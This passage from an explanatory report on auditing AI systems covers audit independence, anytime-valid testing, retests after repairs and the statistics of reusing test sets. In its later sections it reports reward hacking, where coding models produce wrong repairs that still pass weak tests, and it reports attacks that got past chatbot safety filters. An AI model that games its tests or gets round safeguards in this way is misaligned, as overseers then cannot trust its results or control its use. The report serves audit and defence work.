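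The joint paper itself drew an objection because four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics and the chief executive was listed last, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. Young and colleagues compared this with medicine, where company-funded trials favour the sponsor more often, even when the methods are rigorous, because companies can influence what gets published and how researchers interpret it. The auditors answered that company staff "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results", and that the audit team alone wrote the original report.

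The two documents differ on one point. For their own report, Wilson and colleagues trained new models using other ways of filling in missing data. One was fairer than the company's model at a strict cut-off but identified only 68% of the good performers, compared with 75% for the company's model. Another was about as fair as the company's model and identified 77%. The auditors suggested that its method might be the best choice, but warned that the result might not hold for other data. In the joint paper, they write that they could not find a model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they leave out the figures. The differences are small, and perhaps the authors decided that they didn't matter, but an outsider can't tell whether pymetrics influenced that sentence. This is a good reason for auditors to publish their own report alongside any joint paper,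 as these auditors did, so that outsiders can compare the two accounts.

Ryan Carrier, director of ForHumanity, which trains AI auditors, made the most sweeping objection. He told HR Brew that such reviews are "a consulting gig" until they have independent standards, certified practitioners and "no feedback loop" to the company. Taken literally, this would rule out every repeated audit with fixes. It makes more sense as a warning about what the auditor tells the developer. The auditor has to report faults so that the developer can repair them, but need not reveal what it will try next.

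### What happened to real applicants

Later data suggest that the narrow scope mattered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable. But when each position was analyzed separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants (10.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those 82 positions.

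The auditors may still have been right about the code. A model can pass when tested on a bias group of past players but fail on the people who apply for a particular job. Wilson and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. They couldn't check whether the bias group resembled real applicants, and took some reassurance from the company's promise to retest deployed models and replace any that failed. Those retests were outside the audit's scope. The company's manual also called for a separate test of each position, so the auditors could have compared its practice with its own rules if they had been allowed to examine it.

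The later study is also limited because most applicants did not state their race, and adverse impact alone doesn't prove illegal discrimination. It's unclear what the company's own retests found. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Working safeguards

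The pymetrics contract fixed the scope before anyone had seen results. This stops a company from dropping a topic once the results look bad, and an auditor from changing the question until something fails. But a fixed scope can keep an auditor from examining the most important problem, as the retests show.

The contract can solve this by letting the auditor add questions after testing begins, but letting neither side remove any. Each addition needs a reason that the contract describes in advance, such as a finding whose cause lies outside the original scope. The auditor still answers the original questions, so readers can see what the audit added and why. The company will probably want a limit on the extra time and cost.

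The auditor and developer should also agree in writing on the criteria for closing a finding before they know what the findings are. In the hiring example, the repair reduced rejections from 140 of 200 altered CVs to 40, which the developer could call a success even if the auditor considered it a failure. If they had agreed on a maximum of 10 rejections in 200 new CVs, the finding would clearly have stayed open.

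Auditors also need a rule for when a company refuses access. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means they assume that evidence a party withheld would have hurt its case. An auditor can reason similarly, but the strength of the inference depends on how often companies without a fault also refuse. Suppose that 30% of companies have a certain fault, and that 60% of those would withhold the relevant logs, compared with 20% of the rest. A refusal then raises the probability of the fault from 30% to 56% (0.18 ÷ 0.32), which justifies suspicion but not a finding. A fair rule would let the company propose another route, such as running the auditor's code on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy. If the company rejects every route, the auditor reports the refusal and treats the company's claim as unsupported.

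Finally, an audit team can separate the people who attack the system from the person who deals with the company. This liaison arranges access and passes on technical questions, while the attackers have no contact with the developer's staff. The attackers are then less likely to leak a planned test by accident or go easy on people they have come to like. The separation also slows the work, because attackers can't ask the staff a quick question when the code confuses them. A team of four may not have anyone to spare as a liaison. The Northeastern auditors describe no such division and relied on discretion instead.

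### Testing by betting

An auditor who picks each test after seeing the last result, and stops when the evidence looks convincing, violates the assumptions of standard significance tests. Anyone who repeats such a test after every case will eventually report a fault even in a sound system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* offers a way to choose tests and stop this way while still controlling the error rate.

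Suppose a hiring model must decide correctly for at least 80% of applicants in every group that makes up 5% or more of the total. A group that falls short is a failure mode. The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses, which are assumptions that stand until the evidence overturns them:

- **The model's null:** no failure mode exists.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m cases, this auditor's search will settle on groups that fall short.

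If the evidence overturns the model's null, the model fails the audit. If it overturns the auditor's null, the model passes.

To test the model's null, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each case, the auditor chooses a group and bets the whole stake that the model does badly on it, say with 60% correct decisions instead of 80%. The result multiplies the stake by the ratio of the two probabilities:

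correct decision: 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75

wrong decision: 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2

If the model is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The auditor loses on average if the model is right more often than that. If the model is right only 60% of the time for that group, the average multiplier is 1.25, and the stake typically reaches $20 after about 30 cases.

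When the auditor's stake reaches $20, they can declare a failure with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose many auditors test sound models, each starting with $1. Their average stake isn't expected to grow, but it would rise above $1 if more than one in twenty reached $20 and stopped there. This reasoning holds however long they play and however they choose the next group, so an auditor may stop at any time, provided that they place each bet before they see the result.

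A pass takes longer to establish. The auditor has to bet instead that the chosen groups meet the standard, and can start only at case m. *Adaptive auditing* proves that no valid test can do better, because the auditor might still find the failure mode in the remaining cases. Before case m, a valid test's chance of correctly declaring a pass is no higher than its allowed rate of false passes. If the auditor stops early without reaching $20, the result is inconclusive.

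Even then, a pass shows only that this auditor's search did not settle on a failure mode. An auditor who tests only full-time workers with unbroken careers would pass the hiring model from the earlier example. A second proof shows that if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failing group whenever one exists, then, as the budget grows, a pass comes to mean that there is no failure mode of the specified size. With a limited budget, even such a strategy can miss one.

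The experiments show that an auditor's choice of cases can determine whether an audit finds a fault. In the first, a simulated AI system did worse on chemistry questions, and auditors who fixed their sampling plans in advance often passed it. An auditor who knew where the fault was could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. In the second, the system extracted facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the weakest of 28 categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories, even though it didn't have the category labels.

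This method fits the division of labour described above, because the company and the auditor can agree on the 80% threshold, the minimum group size, the error rate and the budget while the auditor keeps the next target secret. But the guarantee applies only to a system that stays the same, so the auditor has to start again with one dollar after a repair.

### Publishing the first round

Suppose two companies sell hiring models with the same ten faults. Each hires an auditor who finds all ten, and each company then repairs them. One auditor publishes the original findings together with the retests. The other publishes only the final result, that no known faults remain. The models are now equally good, but the public knows much less about the second model.

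Most importantly, readers who can't see the first round don't know how thoroughly the auditor searched. A clean final report could come from someone who found ten faults and checked ten repairs, or from someone who hardly looked, so these readers can't tell how much to trust a pass.

They also learn less about the developer. A developer that was ready to sell a model with ten faults probably has weak testing of its own, and its next model may have similar problems. If nobody hears about the ten faults, the developer has less reason to look for faults itself next time.

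If the faulty version was already in use, the people it rejected don't know that they have grounds to ask for a second look. Other developers also get no warning about faults that their own models may share.

A published list of faults also helps to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose the list has ten faults, and a third auditor attacks the original version and finds eight, four of which are on the list. If the searches were independent and all faults were equally easy to find, there would be about 20 in total (10 × 8 ÷ 4), 14 of which have been found. In practice some faults are easier to find than others, so the true total is probably higher.

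If an auditor publishes a fault, attackers could exploit it before the company repairs it, and a company that hires a thorough auditor may look worse than one that hires a lazy one. A short delay deals with the first problem, and publishing the repairs next to the faults helps with the second. The agreement under which Bommasani and colleagues obtained their data provided for both. It gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper, and the company could remove only confidential information. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start repairs at once and have the paper record them.

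Companies that respond by refusing to be audited are harder to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

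## When a problem found in an audit counts as fixed

A developer can close an audit finding without making the system safer, for example by training the model only on the reported cases or by rewording the company's claims about the system. To judge whether a finding is fixed, readers need to know what the developer changed and what the auditor tested afterwards.

### Five responses to a finding

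In the hiring example, the model rejected 140 of 200 CVs after the auditor added a fourteen-month career break. The developer could respond in five ways, and each needs a different retest.

| Response | What the developer does | What the auditor should retest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | Retrains the model so that a break no longer lowers an applicant's score | The reported CVs, new CVs with other kinds of break, and the model's general accuracy |
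| Patch the reported cases | Teaches the model the right answers for the reported CVs | The same, with most of the effort on new CVs |
| Add an outer filter | Sends every rejected CV with a break to a human recruiter | The whole system with the filter on, including breaks the filter misses and CVs it sends on needlessly |
| Narrow the claim | Says that the model is suitable only for applicants without breaks | Whether the narrower claim is true, and whether customers keep to it |
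| Accept the risk | Changes nothing and records the reason | The facts behind the reason, and the model again if they change |

Testing alone may not show whether a developer removed the cause of a fault or patched it broadly, because both fixes may pass every test the auditor thinks of. An auditor who can see the training data and code can check what the developer changed. Without that access, the auditor can only keep trying new cases, and should report that the fault no longer appears rather than that its cause is gone.

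A filter added around a model leaves the fault in the model itself. If the company later sells the model without the filter, or a customer switches the filter off, the problem returns. The audit report should therefore state that the fix is valid only while the filter is in place. Filters are still useful, particularly when retraining would take months and people are already using the system.

Narrowing the claim is reasonable if the company also changes how people use the product. If employers still run every application through the hiring model, a sentence in the manual won't help an applicant with a career break.

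A developer can also reasonably accept a risk when the fault is rare and repairing it would do more harm, but it should give its reasons in writing. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. It asked outside assessors to review its tests of how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had declined the others. Written reasons let readers challenge a decision, which is hard to do when a report only counts ten findings as "closed".

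### Regression tests and fresh variants

A regression test, which reruns a saved attack after a fix, takes little enough effort to repeat before every release. But the developer has seen the saved attacks, so a pass may mean only that the model now handles those attacks. A fresh variant is a new attack that should trigger the same fault but differs in detail from the reported ones.

Suppose the hiring auditor gives the developer 50 of the 140 rejected CVs and withholds the other 90. After the developer patches the model, the auditor runs three sets of CVs through both the old and new versions. The numbers are invented.

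| CVs | Old version rejects | New version rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 reported CVs | 50 | 0 |
| 50 fresh variants: qualified applicants with other breaks | 35 | 18 |
| 50 unqualified applicants with breaks | 47 | 29 |

The repair looks perfect on the reported CVs, but the new model still rejects 18 of 50 qualified applicants (36%) on the variants. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

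The auditor can learn more by looking at which variants failed. Half of the 50 had a single break of twelve to eighteen months, as the reported CVs did, and the model rejected one of those 25. The other half had a longer break or two separate ones, and the model rejected 17. The developer apparently taught the model to overlook breaks of about fourteen months, and the fault remains for applicants with a longer break or two breaks.

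The last row shows that the new model is worse at rejecting unqualified applicants. It rejects only 29 of the 50, while the old model rejected 47. The new model now seems to accept some people because they have a break. An auditor who tested only qualified applicants would have missed this.

Running the old version on the same variants also shows whether the patch helped beyond the reported cases. The old model rejected 35 of the variants and the patched model rejected 18, so the patch roughly halved the problem. If the old model had also rejected 18, the patch would have achieved nothing beyond the reported cases.

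The comparison matters even more for chatbots, which can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to certain questions 60% of the time. An auditor asks many such questions once and reports 50 that produced harmful answers. If the auditor asks those 50 again, about 20 will get a safe answer even though nobody has repaired anything, because the auditor selected questions that had failed the first time, partly by chance. Asking each question several times, of the chatbot before and after the fix, separates a repair from this effect.

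Once the auditor shows the developer the 18 failed variants, the developer can tune the model to them, so they become regression tests and the next round needs new variants. Even if the model passed 50 out of 50 new variants, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule, and that bound would cover only the kinds of break the auditor thought to include.

### Gender Shades and its retest

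The best-known retest of commercial AI products followed Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The photographs were of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with darker and lighter skin. The products made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women.

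The auditors ran their tests in May 2017 and sent the paper to the three companies that December, with the companies' names removed. They published it with the names in February 2018. All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies or the public in the meantime. They also added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

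| Product | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

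The three named companies' products became more accurate overall and improved most for the group with the most errors. Whether the problem counts as fixed depends on the company. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, but IBM's product still misjudged about one in six darker-skinned women.

On its own replica of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. This narrower claim could be fair if customers also discarded the answers with lower scores, but a customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

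The design can't establish that public naming caused the repairs. The named companies did much better in 2018 than Amazon and Kairos, but nobody had tested those two in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have fallen by 19 percentage points without any naming, about as much as Microsoft's and IBM's. The case for naming would be much stronger if Amazon's rate had been 31% all along. Buolamwini and Gebru also chose which companies to test partly by market share, so the named companies may have differed from the other two in their money or their plans.

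IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is some direct evidence that the audit influenced them. Microsoft also cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than 90%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The audit probably sped up the repairs or directed them at the right group. But Raji and Buolamwini could not separate the effect of being publicly named from the effects of receiving the results privately or competing with two other named companies. Buolamwini had also led the first audit, so she had an interest in finding that it worked.

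Using the same photographs in both years made the two results comparable but didn't show whether the improvement extended to other faces. The companies never had the photographs, but the published paper gave enough detail for them to build a similar set, as IBM did. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that the products might have overfitted to this benchmark and suggested testing them on another.

### Meta's settlement with the Justice Department

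Nobody had set a level at which the companies in Gender Shades could call the problem fixed, but a legal settlement over Meta's housing advertisements did. On Facebook, Meta's software selects which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see an advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this software, among other features, discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing, but under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) it paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

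The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. Each time Meta displays an advertisement to somebody counts as one impression. For each group, the system takes the difference between the group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the advertisement's impressions. The audience share is weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each person normally sees. Variance is half the sum of the differences for all groups. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

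In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets, which the department said would take effect in stages. Meta had to report its results every four months to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers the fifth round, from May to August 2024. The results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were as follows.

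| Variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met four slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse had verified compliance in its second, third and fourth reports as well.

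Under the agreement, if Meta missed a target, it would have to explain the likely cause and say what it was doing to meet the target in the next round, and Guidehouse would work with it on the problem. After two misses in a row, either side could start a formal dispute, which might end in court. Few voluntary audits combine repeated rounds with a fixed threshold for success, as this one does.

Guidehouse could check only some of what Meta told it. It created artificial data to test how Meta sampled users and estimated race, but for real advertisements it had only aggregated figures from Meta. It recalculated the results from these figures and matched all eight of Meta's percentages exactly. This was good evidence that Meta had calculated the percentages correctly, but Guidehouse could have missed an error in the figures Meta supplied.

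Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, raised a more basic objection, that Meta could meet the targets without giving anyone more access to housing advertisements. They identified three gaps:

- Meta could balance impressions by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few people.
- Every advertisement counted equally, however many people saw it.
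- Meta could reduce a disparity by showing the advertisement less to the favoured group, without showing it more to anyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how much the second gap could matter. Suppose 920 of 1,000 advertisements receive 2,000 impressions each and the other 80 receive a million each. If Meta balanced only the 920 smaller ones, 92% of the advertisements would comply, enough to meet the 10% target on sex, but about 98% of all impressions would come from the unbalanced advertisements. Imana and colleagues showed that the terms allowed this, not that Meta did it.

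They also bought advertisements themselves and ran each one in pairs, with and without the system. The system reduced variance, but it also reached fewer people and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so a landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer potential tenants. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so it could not have detected this. When Imana and colleagues instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The repair met its targets and worked as designed, but it had a side effect that Meta could probably have avoided.

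The settlement had a fixed end date that did not depend on results. Williams (2023), in *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl*, told the court on behalf of both parties that its term would run until 27 June 2026. Meta had to operate the system only during that term. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest dated October 2024 and revised that December. At one report every four months, about five more reporting periods would have followed before the settlement ended. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* had no entry after January 2023 when the Clearinghouse last updated it in November 2025, so neither side appears to have taken a dispute to court by then. A regulator that wants a repair to last could require further tests after such a settlement expires.

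### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI companies' safeguards in a way that resembles a repeated audit. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the work that September.

| Company and tester | What they tested | Access | Problems reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
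| OpenAI and CAISI | Security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user | The product, including early access | Two new vulnerabilities | One business day |
| OpenAI and AISI, from May 2025 | Safeguards against biological misuse | Unreleased safeguards, models trained not to refuse, and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | More than a dozen reports | No figure published |
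| Anthropic and both institutes | Filters that block dangerous requests to Claude | Unreleased versions, internal documents and the filters' scores | No count published | No figure published |

The two ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities show why a company should be slow to accept a risk. CAISI's testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with another weakness, and the attack worked about half the time. A developer assessing each flaw separately might have left both in place.

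OpenAI made the repair within one business day, which is fast. But its account doesn't include the repaired product's failure rate on new variants of the attack, so outsiders can't tell from it how well the repair held.

AISI's work with OpenAI was closer to the full cycle. The testers probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. Some reports led to engineering changes, and others to retraining the filters. Anthropic described one case in which the testers found a general way around its filters. It restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method. Removing the cause should protect against more variants than a patch would, though Anthropic published no before-and-after rates to confirm it.

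The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which problems to describe. These accounts are good evidence that outside testers can find real faults in well-funded products and that companies act on the reports, but weaker evidence about what share of the reported problems the companies fixed.

### Microsoft's break-fix rounds

Microsoft gave more of a before-and-after comparison for Phi-3, its 2024 family of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. The developers trained the model on examples of safe behaviour and ran standard safety tests. Microsoft's own red team then attacked the model with single questions and longer conversations. The developers turned the weaknesses it found into new training data and repeated the cycle.

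Microsoft reported that the amount of harmful content the red team could obtain fell by about 75% on average. In its technical report on Phi-3, it warned that the percentages of harmful responses were inflated because the testers were trying to provoke them. The relative fall is therefore more informative than the rates.

Even a relative fall in harmful answers is hard to interpret when attackers choose their own tests. If a red team gets fewer harmful answers in the fourth round than in the first, the model may be safer, or the team may have run out of ideas. Running the fourth round's attacks on the first version of the model would help show which. The red team also worked for the company that built the model, so this cycle of attacks and fixes is better evidence about how to repair a model than about how to certify one.

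### Checking repairs by running them

Asking an expert or another AI model whether a fix looks right is much easier than testing it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measures how badly this shortcut can fail for tests used to train coding models. Developers give a model a software fault to repair and reward it if the repaired program passes a set of tests. If the tests are weak, wrong repairs also earn the reward, and the model learns to produce more of them.

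Rajan asked an AI model to write wrong repairs that would still pass the tests, and compared their behavior with that of the known correct repair. The model succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Another AI model then wrote additional tests meant to catch the wrong repairs, and an AI judge decided whether each new test would catch them.

A new test is useful only if the correct repair passes it and the wrong repair fails it. Across four versions of the experiment, the judge approved 92 tests, and for 61 of them Rajan could run the code to determine whether they met these conditions.

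| Result of running the approved test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| The correct repair passes and the wrong one fails, so the test works | 31 |
| The correct repair fails, so the test rejects good work | 14 |
| Both repairs pass, so the test catches nothing | 16 |

The judge was therefore wrong about half the time. In the clearest comparison, it labeled seven of eight weak tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the code confirmed only one of those repairs. An earlier version of the paper reported that nine of eleven tasks had been repaired, and Rajan corrected this after running the tests.

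Running the code also exposed two mistakes in Rajan's own procedure. In some rounds, the program wrote tests against the wrong set of faulty repairs. In others, it applied only part of a repair and tested the incomplete result without giving a warning. A human auditor can make the same kind of mistake by retesting an old version of a model, or one with different settings. Recording the exact version and rerunning a test that the old version is known to fail would catch many such errors.

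Eight tasks are too few to give a precise rate, and the same family of AI models wrote and judged the tests. But Rajan later applied the stricter check to 324 wrong repairs in the training data of a public coding model, and the procedure produced 290 tests that the correct repair passed and the wrong one failed. So AI models can write good tests if somebody runs the tests before relying on them.

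This check relied on the correct repair that came with each coding task. Most safety findings have no equivalent, because nobody has a perfectly safe chatbot to compare others with. An auditor can approximate such a chatbot with two sets of questions that people have labelled beforehand, one that the chatbot should refuse and one that it should answer. A repaired chatbot that refuses both sets has failed, much like a test that rejects the correct repair.

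### How far repairs carry over to new cases

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues measured how well a quick repair works beyond the reported cases. They gave filters one example of each of several attacks on a chatbot, plus similar attacks that an AI model had generated from those examples. The best filter cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants unlike those it had trained on. An attack that had worked 60% of the time would then work less than 0.25% of the time in its familiar forms and less than 4% in its unfamiliar ones. The repair carried over to new cases, but a regression test limited to familiar forms would have underestimated the success rate of unfamiliar variants by a factor of about sixteen.

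Repairs hold up less well when attackers can study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences for language models. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This is compatible with the results of Peng and colleagues, who tested variants that existed before the filter did, whereas Nasr and colleagues kept looking until they found something that worked. A retest with fresh variants is closer to Peng and colleagues' test, while a product with determined attackers faces the kind of search that Nasr and colleagues ran.

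Evidence from 2026 on coding tests supports the same conclusion. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used collection, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a wrong solution. One of these tasks was to add a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, and the accepted solution blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. Rajan did not run the same attack on the original version, so it is unclear how much the maintainers had improved it, and they may have removed most of its weaknesses.

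The number of faults an audit finds also depends on how capable the attacker is. On the earlier set of 49 tasks, a stronger AI attacker raised the share of tasks that accepted a wrong repair from 22.4% to 57.8%. A finding that an auditor closed in January after a thorough retest may therefore be worth retesting in June with a better attacker, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Some evidence is encouraging. Rajan cites a study in which one AI model repeatedly attacked a set of coding tests while another repaired them. This cut a strong model's success rate at cheating on the tests from 69.9% to 12.1%. Rajan also wrote new tests to catch 12 wrong solutions on a public leaderboard. Run on all 437 solutions to the same tasks that had previously passed, the new tests rejected 19 others as well. Nobody has reviewed those 19, and some may be correct.

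A repair can also work on new variants and still do too much harm elsewhere. In Rajan's experiment, before any filtering, of the tests that gave a clear pass or fail on the correct repair, 61.9% failed it. Safety filters have the same problem if they block harmless questions along with dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%. The agreed criteria for closing a finding can limit both increases.

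## How repeated rounds weaken the tests

A detailed explanation of a fault makes it easier for the developer to repair, but also makes it easier to pass the retest without removing the fault. If the auditor of the hiring model reports only that it failed, the developer may spend weeks looking for the reason. If the auditor adds that the model penalizes career breaks, the developer knows what to repair but still has to write its own test cases. If the auditor hands over the rejected CVs, the developer can start retraining that day, but if it trains only on those CVs, the patch may fail on new variants.

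This can happen without any intention to cheat. A team that keeps whichever version scores best will keep some versions that are better in general and some that happen to suit the test.

A developer who can retake a test benefits even if the auditor reports only a pass or a fail. Suppose a model that doesn't meet the standard has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. Over ten independent tests, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption that the other side has to overturn. If the auditor presumes that a model is unsafe until it passes, ten rounds give the developer ten chances to overturn that presumption. The auditor therefore has to limit the chance of a false pass across the whole series of rounds.

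### How many cases ten rounds need

One way to limit errors is to use more cases. Suppose the auditor wants to measure a model's failure rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Let ε be the allowed error (0.02), δ the chance of a larger error (0.05) and n the number of cases. For a single system chosen before the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

chance of an error larger than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

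Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²), or about 4,600 cases. This is far more than the 300 clean tests in the zero-failure bound, because this bound has to hold for any failure rate.

If the auditor tests T systems on the same cases, the chance that at least one of the T results is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so 2T replaces 2 in the formula. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) compares reusing a test set in this way with drawing a new one for every round. The table also includes reusing a set but reporting only pass or fail. The last column assumes that an expert needs five minutes to judge each case.

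| Arrangement (T = 10) | Cases needed | Total | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test of one system | ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) | 4,600 | 380 |
| Ten systems, all fixed before the first test | ln(2T/δ) ÷ (2ε²) | 7,500 | 620 |
| Ten rounds on one reused set, revealing only pass or fail | ln(2 × 2ᵀ/δ) ÷ (2ε²) | 13,300 | 1,100 |
| Ten rounds with a new set each time | T × ln(2T/δ) ÷ (2ε²) | 75,000 | 6,200 |

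The time needed to label new test cases depends heavily on the kind of case. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 simple examples in a day, at two seconds per example. At that speed, it would be practical for an auditor to label new test sets. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a weapon takes much longer.

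### Counting the feedback histories

The formula for ten systems chosen in advance doesn't cover a repeated audit, because the developer designs each version after seeing the earlier results. Renggli and colleagues account for this by counting every version the developer might submit.

Before the first round there is one version. The developer will respond to a pass with one new version and to a fail with another, so there are two possible versions in round two. Each of those can also pass or fail, which makes four in round three, and so on up to 512 in round ten. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, just under 2¹⁰. The auditor will test only ten of them, but nobody knows beforehand which ten. If the test set gives accurate results for all 1,023, it will be accurate for whichever ten the developer submits. So 2 × 2ᵀ replaces 2T in the formula. (Hubis and colleagues also count the versions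 that the developer might build after the tenth answer, which raises the requirement to about 14,100 cases.)

The number of versions doubles with each round, but the number of cases needed grows only with its logarithm, so each extra round adds only about 870 cases. An auditor who uses the same 4,600 cases for all ten rounds can still guarantee an error of no more than 3.4 points, instead of two.

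Exact scores reveal much more than verdicts. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, so each round multiplies the number of possible versions by n + 1. By the same counting method, ten rounds would need about 138,000 cases, and the auditor would do better to draw ten new sets. Rounding each score to the nearest percentage point leaves 101 possible values and reduces the number of cases needed to about 56,500.

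An auditor can also use fewer test cases by retiring the test set as soon as a model passes, an option in Renggli and colleagues' software. The developer then reaches round ten only after failing nine times in a row. Since only one sequence of results leads to each round, there are ten possible versions of the model, and 7,500 cases are enough. This suits an audit that ends when the model passes. If the developer later changes the model, the auditor needs a new test set.

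### What the formulas assume

The guarantees hold only under these conditions:

- The cases are an independent random sample of the use that the audit is about.
- The developer never sees the cases and learns nothing about them except the verdicts.
- Real use stays the same throughout the audit.
- Apart from the verdicts, nothing that influences the developer's choices depends on the test set.

Adversarial testing breaks the first condition, random sampling, because the auditor picks cases that seem likely to cause trouble. The auditor can partly restore random sampling by following a set procedure, such as drawing accepted CVs at random and adding a career break of random length to each. The formulas then apply to CVs produced by that procedure, but not to those of real applicants.

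When an auditor reports a finding with its evidence, the developer gets some of the test cases, which breaks the second condition. The auditor then has to remove those cases and count only the ones that are still secret.

Anytime-valid testing doesn't help here, because its guarantee applies only to a system that stays the same.

### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of test cases that the developer doesn't have. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to consult one many times without wearing it out. In an audit, it would work like this:

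1. The developer scores a new version on its own open cases and sends the version to the auditor.
2. The auditor's program scores the version on the hidden cases and compares the two scores. It allows a gap of, say, four percentage points, and adds a little random noise to that allowance.
3. If the scores agree to within the allowance, the program returns the developer's own score. The developer learns only that the hidden cases agree.
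4. If they don't agree, the program returns the hidden score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and the auditor needs a new hidden set.

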